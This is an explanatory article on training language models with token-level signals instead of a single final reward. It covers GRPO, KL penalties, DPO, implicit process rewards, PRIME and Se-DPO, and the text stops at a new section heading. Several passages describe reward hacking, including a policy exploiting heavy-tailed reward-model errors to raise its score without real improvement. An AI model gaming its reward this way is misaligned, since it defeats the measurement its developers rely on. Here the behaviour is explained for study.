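# Training language models with token-level probabilities instead of a single final reward

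## How does scoring every token differ from scoring the finished answer?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Reinforcement learning, one of the later stages of training, adjusts those probabilities by trial and error. The model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and an optimiser makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. On mathematics and programming problems, the score usually comes from a verifier, a program or rule that gives a finished answer 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. This final reward comes only when the answer ends, sometimes thousands of tokens after the step that decided the outcome.

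The probabilities are another source of feedback, available at every token. They show how likely the chosen token was, how many alternatives were plausible, and how far a second model's probabilities differ at the same point. Researchers turn these quantities into per-token signals, which are numbers that change how training raises or lowers each token's probability. Whether this works better than a single final reward depends a good deal on what the numbers measure and where they are used in the training step.

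### From a prefix to a probability

The prefix is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. For a given prefix, the network computes one raw score (a logit) for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them. The results are positive probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. A sampler draws one token at random from this distribution and appends it to the prefix, and the cycle repeats until the sampler draws a special end token. A complete response sampled during training is called a rollout.

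The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*). Multiplying thousands of fractions can give numbers too small for a computer to store accurately, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. With natural logarithms, a token of probability 0.9 has a log-probability of −0.11 and a token of probability 0.1 has −2.30.

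Entropy measures how spread out a next-token distribution is:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over all tokens v.

If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.69, the maximum for two tokens. Low entropy means the model is confident, but it can still be wrong. For example, a model that puts 0.99 on the wrong digit has an entropy of only 0.06.

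KL divergence measures how far one distribution p is from another distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)].

The order of the two distributions in a KL divergence matters because the average is taken over the first one. When a student model learns from a teacher model, reverse KL averages the gap between them over the student's probabilities, and forward KL averages it over the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Reverse KL is then 0.37 and forward KL is 0.51. If the student moves to 0.99 and 0.01, reverse KL rises to 0.64 and forward KL rises to 1.61. As the student's probability for the second token approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, but reverse KL never exceeds 0.69 because a token the student rarely writes has little weight in the student's average.

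A student that minimises reverse KL can therefore settle on one of the teacher's options (mode-seeking), while forward KL pushes it to keep some probability on everything the teacher might write (mass-covering). Zhao and colleagues chose forward KL because they were training a model to generate as many different kinds of undesirable output as possible, so that they could lower the probability of those outputs in another model. They note that finding one or a few good modes may be enough for a model that only has to produce high-reward answers.

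### What one training step does to a token

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the prefix is the state, and the next token is the action. The reward is zero at every token except the last. The aim is to maximise the average final reward R over rollouts y, and the policy gradient is the direction in the model's parameters that raises this average fastest. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, derives it in a few moves. The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the average reward is the average of R(y) ∇ ln π(y), where π is the policy. And because the logarithm of a product is a sum, ln π(y) splits into one term per token. The result is

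g = average over rollouts of Σₜ Aₜ ∇ ln π(yₜ | prefix).

Aₜ is the advantage, the weight by which the step raises or lowers the probability of token yₜ. In the derivation it is just R, but developers normally subtract a baseline from R, such as the average reward on the same prompt. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value.

Training on a final reward also gives every token a number, so the two approaches differ in whether that number can vary between tokens within a rollout. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the AI company DeepSeek, describes supervised fine-tuning on written examples, preference training and several kinds of reinforcement learning in the same terms. Each method multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability by a coefficient. The methods differ in which texts they train on and how they compute the coefficient. Supervised fine-tuning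 sets it to 1 for every token, and most of what follows covers other ways to set it.

Even when every token has the same advantage, the size of the change depends on the token's probability. With a softmax, the gradient on the chosen token's logit is the advantage times one minus the token's probability, so a token of probability 0.1 gets nine times the gradient of a token of probability 0.9. The sum in the formula includes only tokens that the policy sampled. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a bad response that is never sampled loses probability only indirectly, when other responses gain some or when a change to similar responses carries over.

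### GRPO and the problem 3 + 4 × 2

The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) estimates a separate advantage for each token, using a second network that predicts the eventual reward at that token. But this network takes up memory, and Lambert notes that researchers have not settled how best to train one on top of a language model.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without it. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt, scores each one, and gives every token of rollout i the advantage

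Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

For example, a model produces a group of four rollouts for the prompt 3 + 4 × 2, and one reaches the correct answer, 11. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Rollout | First step | Second step | Final reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 2 = 8 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 1 | +1.73 |
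| B | 4 × 2 = 8 | 3 + 8 = 12 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 3 + 4 = 7 | 7 × 2 = 14 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 4 × 2 = 6 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 0 | −0.58 |

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives a closed form for rewards of 0 and 1 that matches these numbers. If a share p of the group is right, each token of a right rollout gets √((1−p)/p) and each token of a wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)). For one right rollout in a group of four, software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G gives +1.5 and −0.5. A variant called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives +0.75 and −0.25. The division matters most when nearly all rollouts are right or nearly all are wrong. DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts per question, and if only one is right, each of its tokens gets +7.94 while each token of the other 63 gets −0.13.

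Rollout B has a correct plan and a correct first step, and it fails only at the last addition. GRPO still gives every token of "4 × 2 = 8" the same advantage of −0.58 as the wrong "12".

Scoring only the finished answer still works because much of the error cancels across the group. The token "8" after "4 × 2 =" gets +1.73 in rollout A and −0.58 in rollout B, a net advantage of +1.15 if the two rollouts are equally long. The wrong token "6" at the same point gets −0.58. If all four rollouts had begun with "4 × 2 = 8", the updates to that step would have cancelled, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. Over enough samples, good steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so their net advantage is positive. But this relies on sampling the same steps many times, and in a long answer almost every prefix occurs only once.

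### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens contributed to success or failure. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Chenchen Zhang's (2026) survey of 69 papers on the subject, describes how the problem grows with the length of a rollout. A rollout is about 500 tokens for an easy school problem and 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. For software agents that call tools over dozens of turns, it can exceed 100,000. If every token in such a run receives the same credit, a single wrong call in the third turn gets the same penalty as all the sound work after it. Zhang judges that uniform credit works reasonably well for single answers and badly for long agent runs.

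The correct credit for a step is usually defined as the change in expected reward from before the step to after it. As a hypothetical example, suppose the policy solves 3 + 4 × 2 in 25% of attempts from the bare prompt, 60% after writing "4 × 2 = 8", and 0% after writing "3 + 8 = 12". In rollout B, the first step then gets a credit of 0.60 − 0.25 = +0.35 and the second gets 0 − 0.60 = −0.60. These add up to −0.25, the final reward of 0 minus the initial expected reward of 0.25. GRPO computes the same −0.25, divides it by the standard deviation, and assigns the whole result to each token.

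Nobody knows those percentages, but one can estimate them by stopping at a prefix, sampling several continuations and counting how many succeed. This requires a great deal of extra generation. There is also no single true value to estimate. Chenchen Zhang stresses that the credit of a step depends on which alternative one compares it with and on which model finishes the answer. A weak model may fail after a good first step that a strong model would turn into a solution.

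### Groups that are all right or all wrong

The final reward also fails when the four rollouts are all wrong or all right. Each reward then equals the mean, so GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero and the verifier's scores produce no update.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a neat identity behind this. For rewards of 0 and 1, the GRPO update on a prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average gradient of the right rollouts and that of the wrong ones. The multiplier is 0.43 when one rollout of four is right, 0.5 when two are, and 0 when the group is unanimous. (Their analysis leaves out the penalty for drifting from a reference model, which GRPO often adds and which can still move the policy in such a group.)

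How often a group is unanimous, with every answer correct or every answer wrong, depends on the problem's difficulty and the group size. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G is unanimous with probability p^G + (1−p)^G, as *Where Groups Split* (2026) also derives. For a prompt with a 25% success rate and groups of four, that is 32%. With groups of eight, it is under 1% for a prompt the policy solves half the time and 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and got 44% for groups of eight. The figure would differ for a stronger or weaker model than the one that produced those solve rates, but it suggests that much of the computation spent on rollouts can be wasted, on the hardest problems as well as the easiest.

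### Three roles for a per-token signal

A per-token signal can affect the advantage in three different ways. Rollout B, which has a good first step but a wrong answer, illustrates the differences.

Token-level scoring can redistribute the final reward by giving the tokens of a rollout different shares. The shares add up to the reward (less any baseline), and the goal of training stays the same. In the example above, the good step gets +0.35 and the bad one gets −0.60, so the total is still negative, because the answer is wrong. Another approach borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each piece of an answer with its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the pieces. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Shuyuan Zhang, 2025) proposes using it to split up the score of a reward model, a network that learns to grade whole responses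 from human comparisons. Such a network tends to misjudge half-finished responses because it never saw them in training, so having it grade them directly is an unreliable shortcut. Calculating Shapley values exactly takes 2ⁿ evaluations for n pieces, or about a million for twenty.

The signal can also replace the final reward with another goal, such as agreement with a teacher or the model's own confidence, so the advantage no longer comes from the verifier. If the signal is confidence and the model wrote the wrong answer "12" with probability 0.95, training makes that answer more likely, because the signal doesn't measure correctness. Developers often add such a signal to the final reward instead of replacing it, which trains the policy toward a compromise between the two goals.

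The remaining option is to weight the final reward, so that Aₜ = wₜ × A with a weight wₜ of zero or more. The verifier's result still determines whether tokens become more or less likely, and the token-level signal determines which tokens change and by how much. For example, a rule might keep only tokens with an entropy above 0.5 nats. If the policy's entropy was below that threshold at "8" and above it at "12", then "8" gets 0 and "12" gets −0.58. Such a rule can't raise the probability of any token in a wrong answer, even if that token was a good choice.

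The roles also differ when every rollout in a group receives the same reward. If every rollout fails, GRPO's advantage is zero, so weighting it has no effect. Redistribution can still produce an update if the shares come from separate estimates of each step's value. Rollout B's +0.35 and −0.60, for example, would stay the same even if the other three rollouts had also failed. Those shares would all be zero only if no continuation from any prefix ever succeeded. A replacement signal would still produce an update in that case, which is part of why it is both appealing and dangerous.

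Chenchen Zhang's survey makes a related distinction between 56 methods that change how a signal derived from the outcome reaches individual actions and 13 neighbouring works, some of them on distillation or reward shaping, that support training without directly estimating which action was responsible. This matters for judging results because a redistribution scheme with poor estimates mostly makes learning slower or noisier, whereas a model can fully optimise a replacement signal and still get worse at the task. Shuyuan Zhang warns more generally that badly built dense rewards encourage reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the achievement it was meant to measure.

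### Whose probabilities?

The same token can get very different scores depending on which model supplies the probabilities. Using the policy itself requires the least extra computation, since its log-probabilities and entropy come from a calculation that training already performs. These values describe the policy's confidence and contain no outside information.

A reference model is a frozen model, usually a copy of the policy from before training. The two models are usually compared with a log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a token to the reference model's. If the policy gives "12" a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.4, the log-ratio is ln(0.5/0.4) = +0.22. Training has made this token somewhat more likely, but the log-ratio doesn't measure whether that change is an improvement.

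A teacher is a model whose probabilities the student, the model being trained, should move towards. It may be a stronger model, or the same model with extra information such as a worked solution. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores tokens that the student wrote. Suppose the student wrote "8" with probability 0.9 and "12" with probability 0.5, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The log-ratios of teacher to student are then +0.10 and −3.91. The large negative value identifies "12" as the faulty token from a single rollout, without a verifier. This works only because the teacher can add correctly, and a teacher prone to the same mistake would score "12" highly.

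All of these signals depend on how likely some model is to write each token. Chenchen Zhang classes both probability ratios between policies and learned graders as proxies for credit until someone checks them against the results of continuing the answer or changing the step.

Step scores try to measure correctness more directly. Human labellers can mark each line of a solution as right or wrong, or software can sample continuations from the end of each line and count how many reach the correct answer. Either kind of label can train a process reward model, a network that grades the steps of new solutions. Sampling scales much further than labelling by hand. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a search procedure that produced 1.5 million step annotations from the training questions of one mathematics dataset. Human labels also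 contain errors, and *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a carefully labelled public dataset, are wrong.

*DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that uses step scores in the same update. The algorithm normalises the scores across the group, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. A mistake therefore counts against the step that contains it and the steps before it, but not the steps after it.

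Training methods sometimes compute a signal at each token but then combine the values into one that every token shares. For example, many set-ups penalise the policy for drifting from the reference model and measure the drift token by token. According to Lambert, PPO subtracts each token's penalty at that token, while RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, sums the penalties over the rollout and includes the total in the final reward, so every token gets the same advantage. Averaging a teacher's scores has the same effect. If the log-ratios for three tokens are +0.10, +0.10 and −3.91, their mean is −1.24, and giving that value to all three tokens loses the location of the mistake, which token-level scoring was meant to identify.

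## How does the ratio between two models' probabilities act as a penalty or a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the log-ratio as a penalty. Developers train the policy to score well on a reward model built from human comparisons, and subtract a penalty when the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's. The log-ratio can also serve as a reward. If β is the strength of the penalty, then once a policy reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty, β times the log-ratio at a token equals how much that token changed the answer's prospects. Most problems with using the log-ratio as a reward come from applying it to models that are far from that optimum.

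### The penalty at each token

Write π for the policy, π₀ for the reference model and R for the final reward. At each token the policy receives

rₜ = −β ln [π(yₜ | prefix) / π₀(yₜ | prefix)],

and at the last token it also receives R. Over the policy's own rollouts, the log-ratios of a response add up on average to KL(π‖π₀), so training maximises

average R − β KL(π‖π₀).

In the earlier example, the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.4. With β = 0.1, the penalty for that token is 0.022. A token that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model gets a small reward instead. These amounts add up over a long response. With the same β, an average log-ratio of 0.01 over 1,000 tokens gives a total penalty of 1, which cancels the whole reward for a correct answer.

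The best policy under this objective has a known form, from which Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start their analysis. The optimal probability of a whole response y is

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which then becomes β ln Z − β KL(π‖π⋆) for any policy π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at π = π⋆.

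For rewards of 0 and 1, the formula multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β). If the reference model solves a problem in half of its attempts, π⋆ solves it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.995% of the time at β = 0.1. The right answers keep their proportions relative to each other, so a method that accounted for a tenth of them before training still does afterwards. A response that the reference model never writes stays at zero. Without the penalty, a policy that wrote one right answer word for word every time would be just as good. (If a stronger teacher takes the place of the reference model, the same penalty trains the policy to imitate the teacher.)

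### When the reward model is wrong

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and it tends to be least reliable on text unlike its training data. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the main purpose of the penalty as keeping the policy close to text on which the reward model's errors are small. Suppose the reference model would write some odd string once in a million attempts, and the string scores highly. If the policy writes it half the time, the log-ratio for that string is 13.1, which produces a large penalty. The paper also cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in which true quality began to fall once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew too large.

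Kwa and colleagues prove that even a strict penalty does not always solve this. They split the reward model's score into the true quality of a response and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score, a KL divergence close to zero, and a true quality no better than the reference model's.

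A policy can raise its average score while staying close to the reference model by writing hugely overrated responses more often than that model does, but still rarely. As a hypothetical example, suppose the reference model's chance of writing a response overrated by more than t points is 1/t². A policy that overrates by more than 1,000 points in 1% of its responses, instead of one in a million, gains at least 10 points of average score with about 0.08 nats of KL divergence. If one response in 100,000 is instead overrated by more than a million points, the policy still gains at least 10 points, and the divergence drops to 0.00015 nats.

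If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the optimal policy's true quality instead rises without limit as β falls towards zero, provided that quality has no upper bound.

Real reward models seem to be closer to this second case. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 sequences from Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. The good result also requires errors to be independent of quality, which the researchers doubt is true in practice. They conclude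 that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

A verifier that returns 0 or 1 rules out this failure because its errors can't exceed 1. It can still accept a wrong answer, in which case π⋆ raises that answer's odds by e^(1/β), the same factor as for a right answer.

### From the penalty to a reward for each token

The formula for π⋆ describes whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues work out what it implies for single tokens. The quantity they need is the soft value of a prefix. When the only reward comes at the end, it is

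V(prefix) = β ln [average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's continuations].

This value is a prediction of success that gives more weight to better continuations, because a policy in training can learn to avoid the worse ones. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove that it lies between the plain average reward and the maximum reward. It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks.

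At each prefix, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for a token by exp([V(new prefix) − V(old prefix)]/β). Taking logarithms gives

β ln [π⋆(yₜ | prefix) / π₀(yₜ | prefix)] = V(new prefix) − V(old prefix).

At the last token, R takes the place of V(new prefix). When these terms are added up over a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the ends remain:

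sum of β × log-ratios = R − V(prompt).

So the log-ratios of the optimal policy redistribute the final reward over the tokens, less a constant that depends only on the prompt.

A tree with two steps shows this in numbers. Let β = 1. The first token is A or B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The second token completes a right or a wrong answer, and the reference model gets it right with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. The soft values are

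V(A) = ln(0.8e + 0.2) = 0.865,

V(B) = ln(0.2e + 0.8) = 0.295,

V(prompt) = ln(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.620.

Choosing A therefore earns 0.865 − 0.620 = +0.245, and choosing B earns 0.295 − 0.620 = −0.325.

| Response | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then right | +0.245 | +0.135 | +0.380 |
| A, then wrong | +0.245 | −0.865 | −0.620 |
| B, then right | −0.325 | +0.705 | +0.380 |
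| B, then wrong | −0.325 | −0.295 | −0.620 |

The token scores in a response add up to 1 − 0.620 = 0.380 if the answer is right and 0 − 0.620 = −0.620 if it is wrong, regardless of which tokens came before the answer. Within a response, the token that most changed the odds of a right answer gets the largest score, positive or negative. When a wrong answer follows A, most of the penalty falls on the second token, where the mistake happened, and when a right answer follows B, most of the reward is for the recovery.

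β affects how much of the blame each token gets. At β = 0.05, the first-token scores in this tree shrink to about +0.02 for A and −0.05 for B, and a wrong second token after A gets −0.99. With a penalty this weak, the optimal policy can recover from B almost every time, so starting with B is only a small mistake.

### Direct preference optimisation as token credit

Computing the token rewards requires the optimal policy, which the token rewards were supposed to help find. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero.

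Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns the log-ratios from data instead. Each training example is a prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one. DPO adds up β times the log-ratios over each response and minimises

−ln σ(total for the preferred response − total for the rejected response),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Both responses start from the same prompt, so V(prompt) cancels and nobody has to compute it. The loss contains only the totals, but Rafailov and colleagues show that a DPO model can represent any per-token reward consistent with the preferences, up to changes that leave the optimal policy the same.

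To test whether the log-ratios of individual tokens are meaningful, researchers used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the offer from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position, and coloured each token by its log-ratio. Both errors stood out and the colours barely changed elsewhere, although the training data had labels only for whole summaries. This is encouraging, but the researchers call the check qualitative, and the errors are blatant.

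The trained model's probabilities can also steer a search. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step instead of sampling one token. If the model's log-ratios encode a reward, searching for probable responses also means searching for high-reward ones. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate (the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-chosen ones) by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which looks like the overoptimisation seen with separate reward models.

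The scores are also awkward to read because their average over tokens drawn from the reference model is never positive. The average of β times the log-ratio is −β KL(π₀‖π), which in the tree is (0.245 − 0.325)/2 = −0.04. Developers often prepare the reference model by fine-tuning it on the preferred responses, so it tends to write those responses, and their average log-ratio has to fall during DPO. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often makes preferred responses less probable. A preferred response can end with a negative total, as long as the rejected response's total falls further.

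### Reward shaping, and where its guarantee stops

Extra rewards in the middle of a task usually change which behaviour earns the most. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that potential-based reward shaping doesn't. This method adds Φ(new prefix) − Φ(old prefix) to the reward at each token, where Φ is any function that gives each prefix a number and is zero at the end of a response. Over a complete response the additions sum to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt, so the ranking of responses and the optimal policy stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the log-ratio of the optimal policy has this form, with the soft value V as Φ.

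The guarantee holds even if Φ is a poor estimate of success. Suppose a value network overrates B at 0.72 instead of 0.295. The first token B then wrongly gets +0.10, and a correct second token gets 0.28 instead of 0.705. The total is still 0.380, because the overestimate raises the first token's reward and lowers the second's by the same amount.

Learned log-ratios give no such protection, because their total is itself an estimate of R − V(prompt). Suppose a trained model's first-token scores are −0.11 for A and +0.10 for B, with the second-token scores as in the table. These scores are possible because the corresponding probabilities, 0.447 and 0.553, add up to one. A right answer through A totals 0.02, and a right answer through B totals 0.80. The second-token scores don't cancel the error in the first, so a policy trained on these scores learns to prefer B, even though the reference model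 fails four times out of five on that route.

A token's update also depends on how the training step uses the scores. Policy-gradient methods commonly set a token's advantage to the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. With exact log-ratios, that sum is R − V(prefix before the token). In the rollout "A, then wrong", the good first token therefore gets −0.620, the same as it would from a final reward with a baseline. The token's own score of +0.245 locates the mistake better, but if it is used alone, the intermediate values no longer cancel, and any error in the values goes straight into the update. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off: one-step differences are easy to compute but biased, while full returns have little bias but a lot of noise. Generalised advantage estimation, which PPO normally uses, mixes the two.

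### Process rewards from outcome labels

Step labels for a process reward model take a lot of computation to produce. Math-Shepherd, a well-known labelling method, samples eight continuations from each step, so a ten-step solution needs 80 extra rollouts. Yuan and colleagues propose getting step scores from a model trained only on whether whole answers were right.

They train a second language model φ, which serves only as a reward model, and define the score of a response as

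s(y) = β ln [φ(y) / π₀(y)].

The training loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the outcome label R:

−R ln σ(s(y)) − (1 − R) ln [1 − σ(s(y))].

This score is a sum of one term per token, and adding the terms within a step gives that step's score. Other losses, including the one from DPO, also work for training. The resulting model is called an implicit process reward model.

They justify the split by showing that the scores up to any point sum to the soft value of the learned reward s at that prefix. This is true because φ's probabilities for all continuations add up to one, so the ratio φ/π₀ averages to one over the reference model's continuations. The identity holds for any two language models, even if neither was trained for this purpose, so it guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the learned reward but not that the learned reward is right.

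Yuan and colleagues trained reward models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and β = 0.05. To test them, three models of different strength each wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to every problem in a standard set of 500. The reward model then chose the solution whose weakest step scored highest. Average accuracy over the nine settings was 50.4% with the DPO loss and 48.4% with cross-entropy. Their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd on the same data reached 47.8% and took about 39 times as much computation to build as the cross-entropy version. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement, though they warn that those labels are noisy.

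In the same experiments, ranking solutions by the plain probabilities of the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no reward training, reached 45.8%. Single attempts by the three models average 39.1%, so more than half of the gain came from choosing solutions to which an ordinary model assigns high probability.

In the theory, φ, the model in the numerator of the log-ratio, is the optimal policy, so it should solve more problems than the reference model. When Yuan and colleagues had the trained reward models solve the problems directly, accuracy fell from 45.2% to 25.8% for the DPO version and 28.6% for the cross-entropy version. Only one of the four versions improved as a solver, to 46.6%, and it was the worst at picking solutions. The models learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they did not become the optimal policy described in the derivation.

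### PRIME

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, because the policy starts to write text that the reward model wasn't trained on. Implicit rewards make it easy to keep the reward model up to date, because it can be trained on the outcome labels that the verifier already provides for each new batch of rollouts. PRIME, the training method in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), updates its reward model this way.

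PRIME starts with three copies of one model: the policy, the implicit reward model φ and the frozen reference model. In each round the policy writes several responses per prompt and the verifier marks them. After a filter drops some prompts according to their success rates, φ and the reference model compute a log-ratio for every token. The same responses and marks then serve to update φ with the cross-entropy loss above, and the policy takes a PPO step with the advantage

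Aₜ = (sum of token scores from t onwards − baseline) + (R − average R of the other rollouts).

The baseline for PRIME's token scores also comes from the other rollouts for the same prompt. PRIME adds these scores, which come from a learned model φ, to the final reward. If φ were exact, its scores would only redistribute that reward across tokens. Since φ isn't exact, the policy trains on a mixture of the verifier's reward and φ's estimate of it.

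Updating φ during training limits the harm from its scoring errors. Suppose φ scores a phrase too highly and the policy starts to produce it in wrong answers. The verifier gives those answers 0, and the next update of φ lowers the phrase's score. Cui and colleagues report that this online update was key to PRIME's success. They also found that φ works better as a source of rewards than as a value model that predicts the outcome from a prefix.

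Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, PRIME needed 2.5 times fewer rollouts than training on the final reward alone and improved results on hard mathematics problems by 6.9%. These figures are the relevant ones for judging token-level scoring. The paper's larger average gain, given as 15.1% in the abstract and 16.7% in the introduction, compares the finished model with the one before any reinforcement learning, so it includes the improvement that the final reward alone would have produced. The finished model also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on several benchmarks using about a tenth as much training data, but those two models differ in much more than their reward.

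PRIME needs fewer rollouts but may not reduce total computation, because it trains a second language model alongside the policy and runs a third to compute the ratios, whereas the final reward on such problems needs only the verifier.

Summing imperfect step scores amplifies their errors, and the policy can exploit steps with scores that are too high. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives this as the reason a rival method called PURE avoids summing. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME applies only to tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome. The paper's method, for agents that act over several turns, learns from pairs of better and worse runs. It scores whole actions instead of tokens, and its log-ratio uses a recent copy of the policy as the reference model.

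### Do the scores mark the decisive tokens?

A reward model can rank whole answers well and still spread its score over the wrong tokens. Gao and colleagues argue that this is likely when training constrains only the total score. If a correct answer's total is 0.380, the model could split it into +0.245 and +0.135, or give all of it to a phrase such as "the final answer is" that happens to be common in correct solutions. The identity from the previous experiments doesn't prevent this, because it determines a prefix's score only once the learned reward is fixed for every possible continuation, and training covers only a tiny fraction of those.

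Gao and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors in the steps of a solution. With Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, the DPO reward model had an F1 score of 27.8 and the implicit process reward model 25.4, on a scale from 0 to 100 that balances missed errors against false alarms. Their alternative keeps the log-ratio but trains its average over each prefix of a response to predict whether the full response ended up right. All prefixes of a response get the same outcome label, including those before a mistake, so each label is a noisy sample of the prefix's chance of success. This training raised F1 to 39.1.

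The ability to pick the best of several complete answers rose much less, from 25.1% and 26.3% with the two older methods to 28.1%. This fits the argument, because ranking whole answers depends only on the total. Using the new scores as the reward in GRPO led to an average accuracy of 16.3%, compared with 14.0% for the DPO reward model. Also using them to update probable tokens that the policy did not sample added 0.4 points and required no further rollouts. However, an F1 of 39.1 is still low, and these figures come from a very small model.

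Another way to test the scores is to check whether the same tokens keep the largest ones as training continues, as they should if a few tokens decide the quality of a response. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) tracked the log-ratios through an ordinary DPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They compared the 20% of tokens with the largest log-ratios in absolute value at an early and a late stage, and found a 56% overlap.

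They then measured the same thing for their own method, which learns a separate weight for each token's contribution to the DPO loss. The early and final top 20% of tokens overlapped by only 33.6%. Two random selections would overlap by 20% on average, so the early weights only modestly predicted the final ones. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because every log-ratio starts at zero and the first differences are mostly noise. Zhao, Wang and Wu suggest that this early noise explains a previous finding that DPO's token scores can give too much importance to punctuation and line breaks.

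Because token scores are unstable, computing them once and treating them as fixed is a problem. The instability doesn't show that the late scores are right, since a model can converge on the wrong tokens. Nobody in this experiment labelled the decisive tokens, and testing whether the scores move the policy in a useful direction would require examining the gradients directly.

Se-DPO keeps recalculating the weights. After a short warm-up with equal weights, a tiny network computes each token's weight from the size of its log-ratio and the reference model's entropy at that token. The network uses entropy because a log-ratio is less reliable where the reference model spreads its probability over many tokens. Across the later checkpoints, the rank correlation between this entropy and the variance of the log-ratio was 0.86. The weights are never negative and average one within each response, so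 they shift emphasis between tokens without changing the sign of any contribution. The extra computation added about 7% to training time.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and an automatic reward model choosing the preferred responses, Se-DPO raised the win rate from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following. On Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts, the win rate rose from 36.2% to 43.3%. When the weights were frozen after the warm-up, the win rates were only 41.2% and 38.3%, so most of the benefit came from continuing to update the weights. Se-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about a fifth longer than DPO's, but it still led by 9.2 points after a correction for length.

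On MT-Bench, where a judge model rates each answer out of ten, the score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. In a second run with a different source of preferences, it fell from 8.0 to 7.4. That run scored 9.62 in writing, but 4.50 in reasoning, 4.60 in coding and 3.90 in mathematics, the subjects in which a single wrong token most often ruins an answer. Zhao, Wang and Wu don't give DPO's scores for the same categories, so it isn't clear how much of the weakness comes from the token weights.

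## How does a teacher model's probability for each token train a student?

On-policy distillation uses the log-ratio penalty from RLHF, but replaces the reference model with a teacher and removes the reward. The student is trained only to agree with the teacher on the student's own rollouts.

### From soft targets to the student's own text

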